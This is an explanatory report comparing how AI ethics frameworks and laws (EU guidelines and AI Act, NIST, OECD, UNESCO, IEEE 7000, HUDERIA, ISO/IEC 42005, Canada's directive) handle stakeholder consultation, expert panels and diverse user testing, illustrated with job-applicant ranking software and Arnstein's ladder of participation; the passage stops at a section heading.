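# Stakeholder consultation, expert panels and diverse user testing in AI ethics frameworks

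## AI ethics frameworks, stakeholders and degrees of influence

An AI ethics framework is a published document, binding or non-binding, that sets out principles or procedures for building and using artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, international bodies, standards bodies, professional associations and companies issue them. Most recommend or require input from people outside the team that builds a system, through open calls for comment, panels of experts or of people with direct experience, or tests with varied users. How much influence these people have depends on who counts as a stakeholder, when they are consulted, and who makes the decision afterwards.

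### Who issues frameworks, and what force they have

Many kinds of organisation issued AI ethics guidelines from the start. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of ethics guidelines from around the world, lists principles from the ethics unit of the AI company DeepMind, recommendations from the AI Now Institute, an American research centre, a report by the French data protection authority and a briefing by the Institute of Business Ethics in London. The intended readers also varied. DeepMind wrote for itself, the Institute of Business Ethics for firms that use AI, and Norway's data protection authority for developers, suppliers, end users and public authorities. The guidance listed in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) includes documents from the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy states), the World Health Organization, an expert group of the European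 Union, the Association for Computing Machinery (a professional society for computing) and the Beijing Academy of AI. It also includes a 2019 piece by Amnesty International entitled *Ethical AI Principles Won't Solve a Human Rights Crisis*.

*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), which compares AI governance in several jurisdictions, records each document's type (regulation, policy statement, guidance or technical standard) and, separately, whether it is binding. Separating the two is sensible because a document's type does not always determine whether it is binding.

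Voluntary principles state aims, such as transparency or fairness, without saying how to achieve them, and nobody can enforce them. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), whose footnotes go back to 2018, argues that such principles may reduce discrimination and give lawmakers ideas, but are too abstract and too optional to protect human rights on their own. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports little evidence that they have changed how anyone designs AI, though the work it cites for this dates from 2019.

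A technical standard is more specific because it turns an aim into requirements that an auditor can check, including which records a firm has to keep. Firms adopt standards by choice unless a customer's contract or a statute makes them compulsory. Some organisations work on both standards and ethics. For example, the IEEE, an engineers' association, publishes technical standards and also launched a global initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems.

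Regulators and courts can enforce a legal duty to consult stakeholders. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2025) collects laws from the European Union and the United States that give affected groups a part in governing data and AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to seek the views of affected people, where appropriate, when they assess the impact of risky data processing. Colorado's facial recognition law created a task force and required it to include affected people. But a November 2024 draft of California's rules said only that a firm's risk assessment "may involve" outside parties, which is hardly stronger than a voluntary principle. Kaminski and Malgieri see the same weakness in much of the field, where legislators mention participation without specifying a procedure for it.

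### Direct and indirect stakeholders

A stakeholder is a person or group that has an interest in an AI system or is affected by it, including people who never use it. The inclusion of non-users owes much to value sensitive design, an approach that researchers have developed since the mid-1990s to account for human values throughout the design of technology. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a system, from indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never interact with it but are still affected by it.

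The rest of this discussion uses software that ranks job applicants as an example. An employer buys the software from a vendor and enters CVs and application forms. The software returns a ranked list, and a recruiter may read only the top of it.

The direct stakeholders are the recruiters, the managers who read the ranking before choosing whom to interview, and the personnel staff who set the criteria. The applicants are the most obvious indirect stakeholders. Others are the people whose old CVs and career histories the vendor used to train the software, the staff who will work beside the person hired, and qualified people who do not apply because they expect a machine to screen them out. Trade unions, disability organisations and equality regulators have a different kind of stake because they speak or act for some of these people.

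An applicant is thus an affected non-user, someone who does not operate the system but whose life it affects. The boundary is not perfectly sharp. *Value Sensitive Design*, an earlier account of the approach, counts anyone who interacts with a system "or its output" as a direct stakeholder, which could include an applicant who records a video interview for software to score. But applicants have no control over how the system works and usually cannot see the ranking. Their position resembles that of patients in the same account, where designers of computerised medical records often had insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses in mind but gave too little thought to patients' privacy.

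The choice of stakeholders can change what a study finds. *Value Sensitive Design* describes a project in which researchers showed live video of a public plaza on a large screen in an office, to test whether the view benefited workers as much as a real window. They measured the workers' heart rate, gaze and performance on tasks. At the outset, they had also asked whom else the screen would affect, and realized that people crossing the plaza would appear on it without knowing. They surveyed 750 passers-by and interviewed 30 in more depth. More women than men worried about the invasion of privacy, which the measurements of office workers would not have shown.

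The equivalent worry for hiring software is discrimination. Kaminski and Malgieri mention a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned because it was biased against women, and the risk that such software rejects a disproportionate number of disabled applicants. A recruiter who sees only the top-ranked applicants is unlikely to notice either bias.

A full list of indirect stakeholders soon becomes unmanageable, so designers have to choose which groups to include. Friedman and colleagues ask designers to give reasons for including the most strongly affected groups, and consider it equally important that designers explain why they left others out. Kaminski and Malgieri prefer the term "rights-holders" to "stakeholders" because they think affected people should be able to challenge a system together and get it changed. Unlike an interest, which a developer may weigh against other interests, a right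 limits what the developer may do.

### Three occasions for taking part

Outsiders can take part in designing a system, testing it, and writing the rules. In the hiring case, design includes deciding what information the software should use, what makes a good candidate, and whether the employer should use software to rank people at all. Testing requires an existing system. For example, applicants with and without a career gap might submit comparable CVs so that the vendor can see whether the ranking treats them alike. The rules may be a company's recruitment policy, a national regulation, or an ethics framework.

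Stakeholder comments differ in reach. A tester's discovery can lead to a fix in one product, while an amendment to a regulation affects every employer in the country. Kaminski and Malgieri make a similar distinction between micro-level consultation on a particular system and macro-level consultation on policy. They would like lawmakers to connect the two so that feedback on individual systems reaches policymakers.

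*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) gives a rough count of the stages at which people took part in 131 participatory AI projects, with some projects counted under several stages. People took part in problem formulation, or deciding what a system is for, in 85 projects, in governance in 72 and in evaluation in 57. They took part in design in the narrower sense in 24, model training in 16 and model development in only 9. People outside the team were therefore involved mostly in formulating the problem, governance and evaluation, and seldom while engineers built the model.

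Mushkani searched mainly in English and German and warns against reading the atlas as a census. He also excluded projects that ran user tests without giving users any influence over decisions, so the figure for evaluation does not measure how often companies test their products with diverse users. His "governance" category covers the oversight of individual systems as well as the writing of general rules.

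### Arnstein's ladder

Two employers can both report that they "involved applicants" and mean different things. The scale usually used to distinguish such cases comes from American town planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) drew on federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, including Model Cities, on which she had been an adviser. She defined citizen participation as citizen power and arranged it in eight levels according to how far citizens determine the outcome. She said she meant the scheme to be provocative.

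Arnstein called the two lowest rungs of her ladder, manipulation and therapy, non-participation. In manipulation, officials seat residents on a committee to win their support. In therapy, they treat the residents as the problem. Housing authorities, for example, gathered tenants for clean-up campaigns and so kept them away from the subject of arbitrary evictions. The middle group, tokenism, consists of informing, consultation and placation. The top group, citizen power, consists of partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

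Informing is the third rung of Arnstein's ladder. Arnstein thought it could be the most important first step, but officials often provide information late and give people no way to respond. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, black residents pointed out that a plan put four playgrounds in the white half of the neighbourhood and two in theirs. An official replied with a long technical explanation of land costs, and the residents gave in. An employer is on this rung if it states in a job advertisement that software will rank the applications.

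Consultation, the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, means asking people for their views while keeping the decision for oneself. Surveys, neighbourhood meetings and public hearings were the common forms in 1969 and still are. Arnstein's bad example is a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, where officials asked for a show of hands on each part of a finished plan, including whether anyone was in favour of a health clinic. In her good example, planners in Denver had assumed that poor residents needed consumer education lessons because local shops overcharged them. The residents explained that the shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners dropped the lessons in favour of new credit institutions. Arnstein's complaint is that consultation can change a plan but doesn't guarantee that it will. Similarly, a vendor who surveys applicants about its ranking software has not committed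 to acting on their answers.

On the placation rung, people get seats and can be outvoted: two applicants' representatives, say, on a vendor's advisory board of twelve.

Partnership, the sixth rung, means deciding jointly. In Philadelphia, a residents' council won five of eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, part of which it spent on its own planners. No plan could go to the city council until the residents had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences. For hiring software, the equivalent would be a joint board of employers and applicants' organisations on which neither side could change the ranking criteria alone.

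On the two highest rungs of Arnstein's ladder, citizens are given the power to decide. Under delegated power, they hold most of the authority over a particular plan. The New Haven neighbourhood in the show-of-hands example later obtained eleven of twenty-one seats and $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant. Under citizen control, residents run the programme themselves. Arnstein judged that no Model City qualified for this top rung, because elected councils kept the final veto. An employer would come close to citizen control if it bound itself in advance to accept an independent citizens' body's decision on whether to use the software at all.

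Practitioners often use a gentler scale from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), which has five levels: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. IAP2 (2019) pairs each level with a promise to the public. At the consult level, organisations promise to report back on how people's input influenced the decision, which Arnstein did not find in practice. At the empower level, the promise is "We will implement what you decide" (IAP2, 2022). The scale omits manipulation and therapy, perhaps because no organisation would choose them from a list. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) describes a version for data and AI in which publishing a model card (a short description of a model) counts as informing, consumer surveys count as consulting, and a citizen-led governance board counts as empowering.

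Where AI projects stand on these scales depends on which projects one counts. *The Right to AI* (2025) places users at informing or consultation at best. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) sorted 80 research papers by their own four modes (consult, include, collaborate, own) and found that most projects consulted. Only 8 of the 80 let participants influence the model, such as its features or decision thresholds. Mushkani's atlas shows much more participant influence, with 39 community-led projects and only 6 public consultations among its 131. But he included only projects that documented a way for people to influence decisions, which excludes most of the weak cases. Delgado and colleagues' review is probably the better guide to what researchers mean when they call their work participatory, and the atlas is probably the better guide to the more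 serious attempts.

Arnstein knew her ladder was crude. She wrote that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc, and that real programmes might need 150 rungs. The ladder also does not show that higher is always better. Delgado and colleagues say their own scheme does not make ownership the right goal for every project. For example, a user test may leave every decision with the vendor and still reveal that the software misreads the CVs of blind applicants.

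### Five methods

The methods below differ mainly in how people come to take part. None has a fixed place on the ladder, since an organiser can ignore a citizens' panel or bind itself to follow its recommendations. The stages listed are typical.

| Method | Who selects the participants | What the organiser asks of them | Usual stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultation | The respondents themselves, by answering a public call | Comments on a draft or a set of questions | Writing rules |
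| Expert panel | The organiser, for professional or scholarly knowledge | To draft, advise on or rate proposals | Writing rules; design |
| Experiential panel | The organiser, for direct experience of a circumstance or close work with people who have it | What a draft or design gets wrong or leaves out for people in that position | Late drafts of rules; design |
| Citizens' panel | A lottery, adjusted so that the group resembles a population | A considered judgment, after information and discussion | Writing rules |
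| Diverse user testing | The testing team, for differences that may change how well the system works | To try the system, so that the team can compare results by group | Testing |

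## What the frameworks ask for

AI ethics frameworks differ over which outsiders a developer should involve, when and how to involve them, and whether the developer may decline. These differences often depend on a word or two. A vendor of hiring software that never speaks to a job applicant has broken a rule if the wording is "shall consult", ignored advice if it is "should consult", and done nothing wrong if it is "could consult".

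Ten texts are enough to show the range, although *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* reviewed 56. Four of the ten are European. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up in 2018, published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, with seven requirements from human oversight to accountability. The group's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* followed in July 2020 and turns those requirements into questions that organisations answer about their own systems. The EU's AI Act (2024) is binding law. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

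UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) urges governments to introduce ethical impact assessments, which are structured attempts to predict how a system will affect people. UNESCO invited public comments on a draft of the recommendation. Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) applies to the federal government's own systems. IEEE 7000 (2021) sets out a standard process for dealing with ethical concerns during design, and ISO/IEC 42005 (2025), an international standard, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact.

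The American framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its risk management framework, has four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Each function contains numbered outcomes, such as "Govern 5.1", that an organisation should aim for. The newest text is the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which the OECD (2026) approved in January and published in February. It covers engagement in more detail than most of the others.

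### Who should take part

The 2019 EU guidelines define stakeholders as everyone who researches, develops, deploys or uses AI, and everyone whom AI affects directly or indirectly. By that definition, an employer that spoke only to its software vendor would have consulted a stakeholder. In a narrower clause on participation, the guidelines advise developers to consult people the system may affect, and they specifically mention workers.

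The assessment list also includes a question on whether the developer discussed its definition of fairness with the affected communities, for instance through representatives of older or disabled people. A vendor of ranking software might call a ranking fair if it shortlists men and women at the same rate, while a disability organisation might care more about how the software treats career gaps. The High-Level Expert Group on AI suggests that designers, data scientists, procurement officers, front-end staff, compliance officers and managers fill in the list. Some of them may come from outside the organisation, but a vendor could answer every question without involving any applicants.

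NIST treats diversity inside the organisation and engagement with outsiders as separate matters. Under Govern 3.1, a diverse team informs decisions about risk, and NIST's examples of diversity include demographics, disciplines, experience and expertise. Map 1.2 calls for similar diversity among the people who establish what a system is for and where it will operate, and says the organisation should document their participation. Govern 5.1 describes policies to "collect, consider, prioritize, and integrate feedback" from people external to the team about a system's possible effects on individuals and society.

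Govern 5 as a whole concerns "relevant AI actors", a term that may not cover everyone a system affects. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) uses the OECD's definition of AI actors as those who play an active role in a system's life cycle, including those who deploy or operate it. A job applicant doesn't obviously play such a role. Measure 1.3 avoids this problem by listing affected communities separately, alongside users, domain experts and outside AI actors, as people to consult when an organisation assesses its system.

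UNESCO's list is the longest. It includes governments, companies, researchers, the media, human rights institutions, equality bodies and groups for young people and children. UNESCO also calls for marginalised groups to be able to take part meaningfully. The list suits a national AI strategy better than a single product such as a ranking tool, because a vendor could not realistically consult all these groups.

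IEEE 7000 adopts the distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders from value sensitive design, so applicants count as stakeholders from the start. ISO/IEC 42005 has organisations record the parties a system directly affects and other interested parties. This record is useful because a vendor that has listed "applicants with disabilities" will find it harder to claim later that it never thought of them. But the record falls far short of consultation, since an organisation can list a group without asking its members anything.

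Canada's directive mainly requires expert review. Departments score each system with a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns it one of four impact levels. At least one qualified expert must review a system at the second or third level, and at least two must review one at the highest level. The experts may come from another government body, a university, a non-governmental organisation or a specialist contractor. They do not need to have been subject to the kind of decision the system is used to make. A department can also improve its score by consulting outside stakeholders, because the questionnaire awards points for this as a way of reducing risk.

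### At what stage

Frameworks usually ask developers to engage stakeholders "throughout the life cycle", a phrase that appears in the EU guidelines, UNESCO's recommendation and the OECD guidance. The EU guidelines add that developers should seek regular feedback after a system is in use and set up lasting arrangements for it. This is sensible, since some faults in hiring software show up only after months of real applications. But the advice is hard to break, because a vendor that surveyed recruiters once a year could claim to have engaged stakeholders throughout the life cycle even if it had settled every important feature before the first survey.

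A request for consultation is easier to check if it refers to a particular decision, because an outsider can compare the date of the consultation with the date of the decision. The assessment list includes a question about whether the organisation informed and consulted affected workers and their representatives before it introduced the system. The OECD wants stakeholders to have a chance to give input before major decisions that may affect them.

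NIST also connects engagement with a decision, though less directly. Its map function covers a system's purpose, context and likely effects, and NIST expects the results to inform a "go/no-go decision" on whether to proceed with the system. It recommends engaging end users and potentially affected communities during this work. An employer that did so would hear from applicants' organisations while it could still decide against ranking people by software. However, NIST allows the amount of engagement to vary with the system's risk, the makeup of the internal team and the organisation's own policies, so a company whose policy is to consult nobody at this point would not contradict the framework.

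Map 5 and Measure 1 cover later engagement. Map 5.1 covers estimating the likelihood and size of each impact, and NIST lists feedback from outsiders as a possible source, along with past uses of similar systems and public incident reports. Map 5.2 calls for staff and routines to support regular engagement and to record positive, negative and unanticipated effects. The consultation in Measure 1.3 supports regular reassessment.

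IEEE 7000 starts earliest, with engineers exploring the setting in which a system will operate and finding out what people value before they write any requirements. HUDERIA places engagement after a first analysis of the system's context, in which the team looks for risk factors and considers whether the system needs closer study. The team then uses what stakeholders say to judge how serious the possible harms are and plan measures against them, and repeats the exercise as the system changes. This order saves effort on harmless systems, but the team makes its first judgment of risk largely by itself, and people outside may know of a danger that would have changed it.

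### By what method

Most frameworks leave the method to the organisation. The OECD gives meetings, hearings and consultation proceedings as examples. The EU guidelines mention panels where lawyers, technical experts, ethicists, consumer representatives and workers discuss how an organisation uses AI. UNESCO says ethical impact assessments should bring in many disciplines and cultures and help citizens take part. In 2023 it published a questionnaire for these assessments, chiefly for public officials who buy AI systems. The questions cover which groups a system affects and how the project team will engage them.

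IEEE 7000 and HUDERIA describe the work step by step. Under IEEE 7000, a team first describes how the system will operate and whom it will touch. Then it asks stakeholders, or people who can represent them, about the system's possible effects, with the help of three ethical theories:

- **Utilitarian ethics:** what benefits and harms could follow from using the system?
- **Virtue ethics:** what could long use of the system do to people's character?
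- **Duty ethics:** which values matter so much that everyone ought to respect them?

The team ranks the values that emerge, turns them into requirements and designs the system to meet them, recording which value each requirement serves. For example, applicants might object that a ranking gives them no chance to explain a gap in employment. The team might identify the value as respect and require a box where applicants can comment on their own record. An auditor could later check that the box exists. The standard prescribes this process but lets the organisation choose the values, so two vendors could both follow it and build quite different products.

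HUDERIA's stakeholder engagement process begins with an analysis of who may be affected and how vulnerable they are. Members of the project team then consider how their own backgrounds and interests might limit what they notice. Next, they set objectives for the engagement and choose a suitable method, ranging from a survey to joint work on the design. The team's reflection on itself is unusual in such documents. For example, a team of software engineers who have always found jobs easily might realise that none of them knows what it is like to send out two hundred job applications.

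NIST is more precise than most about what an organisation should do with the comments it gathers. Under Govern 5.2, the team that built or deployed a system should regularly incorporate "adjudicated feedback" into its design, which means that somebody decides which comments deserve action before they reach the engineers. NIST doesn't specify who should decide. If it is the vendor's product manager, applicants have only been consulted, in Arnstein's sense.

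Frameworks can use similar words about testing to mean different things. In the 2019 guidelines, the EU experts recommend that as diverse a group as possible should design and carry out the tests. One question in the 2020 list is whether the developer tested the system for specific target groups, which concerns the cases that testers try. Under Measure 2.2 of NIST's framework, the people who take part in evaluations should be "representative of the relevant population", and the evaluation should meet the rules that protect human subjects.

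A representative sample is not always diverse. Suppose 1 per cent of applicants use a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud for blind people. A representative sample of 200 applicants would contain about two of them, too few to show whether the system works worse for them than for others. To find out, the tester would have to recruit extra screen-reader users and report their results separately. NIST's wording allows this but doesn't call for it.

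### How binding the request is

Nobody can enforce the guidelines or the assessment list from the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group describes the list as a self-assessment tool from which organisations can pick the parts that suit their system, and it does not guarantee that a system assessed this way is trustworthy. NIST's framework is also voluntary. Some organisations may choose only a few of its categories, and NIST states that the actions are not a checklist. Under Measure 1.3, organisations consult outsiders "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". Each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, so it also decides when consultation is necessary.

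UNESCO's recommendation has political weight because member states adopted it together, but states apply it voluntarily and it places no duty on companies. HUDERIA is also non-binding. The Council of Europe wrote it to help states apply its convention on AI, which binds the countries that ratify it. The convention requires them to set up risk management that takes account of stakeholders' perspectives "where appropriate", in particular those of people whose rights a system may affect.

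An employer could make IEEE 7000 compulsory for a vendor by refusing to buy ranking software developed without it. ISO/IEC 42005 offers only guidance, so an auditor cannot certify a firm against it. Its companion, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for certification, including that an organisation assess the impact of its AI systems. Consulting affected people is one way to carry out that assessment.

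Canada's directive is mandatory for the federal departments it covers. They must publish the results of their impact assessments, along with either the expert review or a plain summary of it. The directive does not apply to private employers.

#### The EU AI Act: articles and recitals

Most of what the AI Act contains about consulting affected people is in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs in the preamble that explain the law's purposes. Courts use the recitals to interpret the Act's articles, which create duties, but the recitals create no duties of their own.

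The Act classes software that filters or evaluates job applications as high-risk. Under Article 26, an employer must inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace, and must tell people, including applicants, when such a system makes or assists decisions about them. Both are duties to inform, which is the third rung of Arnstein's ladder. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them.

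Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use certain systems for credit scoring and insurance. A city council that used software to rank job applicants would have to carry out the assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not. The assessment must identify the categories of people likely to be affected. The article does not require organisations to consult those people, although recital 96 suggests that organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

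The amendments the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 would have required most organisations to involve representatives of affected groups in the assessment as far as possible, and to give bodies such as equality regulators six weeks to respond. Employers would also have had to consult workers' representatives, with a view to reaching an agreement, before introducing a high-risk system. The final law moved the involvement of affected groups to a recital and replaced the duty to consult workers with a duty to inform them. The AI Act leaves in place any duties to consult staff under other EU or national employment law.

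Participation in design is also voluntary. Article 95 provides for codes of conduct that firms may choose to follow, which can cover diverse development teams and stakeholder participation. Recital 165 encourages developers to involve trade unions, consumer organisations, academics and others.

The more legal force the EU texts have, the less influence they give workers. The non-binding 2019 guidelines give "information, consultation and participation" of workers as an example of good practice. The question about work in the 2020 list mentions only informing and consulting them, and the article in the 2024 law mentions only informing them. Legislators are probably more cautious than expert groups because the duties they write can be enforced against thousands of firms. The General Data Protection Regulation is a partial exception, because one of its articles includes a duty to seek affected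 people's views, but the words "where appropriate" leave room to avoid it.

### The OECD guidance in detail

The OECD's guidance explains how companies should carry out due diligence on AI, meaning that they should continually look for and deal with harm their business may cause. It covers firms that supply money, data or hardware for AI, firms that build and run AI systems, and firms in any other industry that use them. It therefore applies to the vendor of the ranking software, the vendor's investor and the employer who buys the software.

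The OECD includes stakeholder engagement in all six steps of its due diligence process. A company builds responsible conduct into its policies, identifies possible harms, prevents or reduces them, tracks the results, reports on what it has done, and helps remedy any harm it has caused. The OECD considers existing frameworks less thorough than its own on engagement and remedies.

The OECD defines relevant stakeholders as people or groups with "rights or interests" that a company's AI activities could harm, or their legitimate representatives. The word "rights" partly answers Kaminski and Malgieri's objection to stakeholder language. The OECD's examples extend well beyond users: people whose personal data or creative work trained a system, workers who label data, communities harmed by computing facilities, workers monitored by software, and people who depend on public services that use AI.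 It says companies should prioritize those they are most likely to affect and make a special effort to reach the most vulnerable.

The OECD also defines meaningful engagement as "two-way, conducted in good faith and responsive to stakeholders' views". People should receive timely, truthful and complete information, and should be able to comment before the company makes major decisions that may affect them. This definition excludes familiar abuses such as one-way announcements, hearings held after the contract is signed, and surveys whose results nobody reads.

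Engagement should continue throughout the system's life. The OECD lists occasions for it, including internal discussions of a product's purpose, product design, the selection and checking of data, training and testing, everyday use, and evaluation after release. Where AI systems manage workers, regular training should cover what the systems can do and what risks they carry, so workers can take part in the discussion. For software that ranks job applicants, an employers' association and a disability organisation might first discuss whether to rank applicants at all, then examine which old CVs the vendor plans to use, and later review the shortlists the software produces.

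The OECD guidance makes large allowances for practical difficulty. It accepts that a very large company, which may develop or use hundreds of AI systems, might not be able to engage people at several stages of each one. Such a company may instead consult at a higher level and apply what it learns to individual products. Engagement about a specific product "may only be practical for certain high-risk contexts". The OECD encourages small firms, which may lack money and contacts, to pool resources. For example, several small vendors could consult disability organisations jointly, as long as they respect competition law.

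The importance of this concession depends on the type of fault. A company could learn from a general discussion of hiring software that applicants want to know when software ranks them, which applies to every product. It would not learn that a particular product marks down applicants who list a sign language as their first language. The EU classifies recruitment as high-risk, so a firm that followed the EU would have little excuse for avoiding product-level engagement for hiring software. A firm with a narrower definition of high risk could avoid it more easily.

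Confidentiality is another limit. The OECD accepts that trade secrets can legitimately prevent some disclosure and engagement, but it still expects companies to make an honest effort to communicate. Applicants' organisations would want to see the ranking criteria, which a vendor may regard as its most valuable secret. Both sides could cite the guidance, which doesn't settle whether the vendor should disclose the criteria.

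Following the guidance is voluntary, but unlike NIST's framework and the EU assessment list, it has a complaints procedure. The governments that support the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies maintain offices called National Contact Points, where any person or organisation can bring a case against a company. The office offers mediation or conciliation, must publish a final statement and may make recommendations, but it cannot force a company to comply. A trade union could use this procedure to complain that an employer had introduced ranking software without any stakeholder engagement.

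#### The trade unions' objection

The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), which represents unions at the OECD, criticised the guidance on the day it appeared. TUAC's *'Risk-agnostic' approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* argues that the OECD limits engagement to sharing information and consulting. TUAC wanted stakeholders to actively monitor risks and help decide how to reduce them. It also wanted the OECD to recognise collective bargaining, in which unions and employers negotiate binding terms, as a way to regulate AI at work.

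The complaint about decisions is justified for the OECD's definition of meaningful engagement. An employer would satisfy the definition even if it heard a union's objections to its ranking software, explained in good faith why it disagreed, and went ahead. On Arnstein's ladder this is consultation, while a collective agreement on ranking criteria would be partnership. The OECD does tell companies to respect workers' right to form and join unions. That provision makes bargaining possible but does not specify whether it should cover AI.

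TUAC's description is too harsh in other respects. The OECD considers it particularly important, where appropriate, that stakeholders "actively participate in the identification of adverse impacts", and it lists ongoing involvement during use and evaluation after release. Stakeholders who help find harms do more than answer a questionnaire, even if the company alone decides what to do about those harms. TUAC also complains that the guidance does not mention the risks AI poses to workers in the workplace, but the opening chapter briefly mentions workers whom AI systems monitor and harmful labour practices in data work.

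Much of this brevity was deliberate. The OECD chose a "risk-agnostic" approach, which sets out a procedure and leaves companies to identify their own main risks, so that the text will not go out of date. TUAC replies that concrete recommendations on specific risks would have helped unions compare a company's conduct with the standard. This is a strong point, because a union can more easily show that an employer ignored a named risk, such as constant monitoring, than that it carried out a general procedure badly.

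OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations, was also disappointed that the guidance doesn't list the harms of AI, but judged it less harshly. It credits the guidance with emphasising engagement with affected people in every step of due diligence and recommends that campaigners use it. Both TUAC and OECD Watch had commented on the text before publication but, like many people whom organisations consult, they found that the final document left out what they most wanted.

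### The revision of the NIST framework

Of the ten frameworks, only NIST's has clauses on diversity that a government has decided to remove. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. This was a "recommended policy action", not an executive order, but NIST lists it among its tasks under the plan.

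On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment. The draft renames the framework the SI Risk Management Framework, where SI stands for "super intelligence", and keeps the four functions of govern, map, measure and manage. The 2023 version remains the latest finished version.

Read literally, the July 2025 instruction affects only the clauses about who works on a system. It most clearly applies to Govern 3, which gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", but the references to demographic diversity in Govern 3.1 and Map 1.2 could also be affected. The clauses on outside feedback (Govern 5 and Map 5), consulting affected communities (Measure 1.3) and representative evaluations (Measure 2.2) use none of the listed terms, so NIST could follow the instruction without changing them.

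Losing Govern 3 would still make a practical difference. A vendor may find it easier to hire a blind engineer than to organise a consultation, and an engineer is present for small decisions that outsiders never hear about. Without the clause, the framework would rely more on outsiders to notice what the team had missed, and it lets organisations decide how often to ask them.

### The ten texts compared

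| Text | Who | When | Method | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ethics guidelines (2019) | People affected directly or indirectly, including workers; diverse testers | Throughout the life cycle and after release | Consultation, stakeholder panels, regular feedback | Voluntary |
| High-Level Expert Group on AI, assessment list (2020) | Affected communities, workers and their representatives | During design; before introduction at work | Questions for self-assessment | Voluntary |
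| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | A wide range of institutions and groups, including marginalised people | Throughout the life cycle | Ethical impact assessment | Voluntary for states |
| IEEE 7000 (2021) | Direct and indirect stakeholders | From the concept stage, before requirements | Drawing out and ranking values, then turning them into requirements | Voluntary unless a contract requires it |
| NIST framework (2023; draft revision 2026) | Diverse teams; outsiders, users and affected communities | Before the go/no-go decision, then regularly | Feedback, consultation, representative evaluations | Voluntary; consultation depends on the organisation's risk tolerance |
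| HUDERIA (2024) | People whom the system may affect, especially vulnerable groups | After a first risk analysis, then repeatedly | Stakeholder analysis, reflection on the team's position, a chosen form of engagement | Non-binding |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Affected and other interested parties | When the organisation assesses impact, and after significant changes | Documented impact assessment | Guidance |
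| Canada's directive (2019, later amended) | Qualified experts; outside stakeholders earn points | Before the system goes into use | Published expert review; scored questionnaire | Binding on federal departments |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Workers, their representatives and people subject to decisions; affected groups in a recital | Before use at work; before first use for the rights assessment | Information; consultation only encouraged | Duty to inform is binding; involvement is voluntary |
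| OECD guidance (2026) | People whose rights or interests the company could harm, and their representatives | Before major decisions and throughout the life cycle | Two-way engagement, sometimes above the level of single products | Voluntary, with a complaints procedure |

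## The arguments for consulting people, and the objections

A developer might consult outsiders because they know things its own team doesn't, because it owes them a say, or because they will then accept the system more readily. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) separates instrumental goals, such as a more useful system or more legitimacy for its designers, from the intrinsic goal of including people because it is right to do so. The developer's reason affects whom it invites. A vendor of hiring software that wants knowledge may need only a dozen job applicants, provided they notice faults its engineers have missed. If the vendor owes every applicant a say, hearing from twelve is not enough. A vendor that mainly wants acceptance has a motive to invite whoever could cause it trouble.

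### The argument from knowledge

1. People in different positions notice different faults in an AI system.
2. A group whose members notice different faults finds more of them than a group whose members all notice the same ones.
3. Finding more faults leads to a better system.
4. So developers should consult people in different positions.

The second premise follows largely from arithmetic. If each of ten engineers has a one-in-five chance of spotting a certain fault, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If the ten have the same training and overlook the same things, the group's chance may be little better than one engineer's 20 per cent. If the fault appears only when someone uses a screen reader, ten sighted engineers may have almost no chance of finding it, while a blind applicant would encounter it immediately.

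Whether a person's position makes this much difference depends on the fault, and experiments on testers' backgrounds, described later, address this directly. In some cases the first premise is hard to doubt. An engineer who doesn't speak a language can't judge translations into it, for example. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes Masakhane, an online community of more than 400 people from over 20 countries that works on machine translation for African languages. Speakers of the languages gathered the data, built models and evaluated the output, and the project produced benchmarks for translation from English into 39 African languages.

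The third premise is weaker, because somebody has to act on the fault and people may not agree that it is one. A recruiter may be happy with software that finds ten good candidates in a minute, even if it never shows her an eleventh who was better, but the eleventh candidate will consider that omission a fault.

### Hong and Page's theorem

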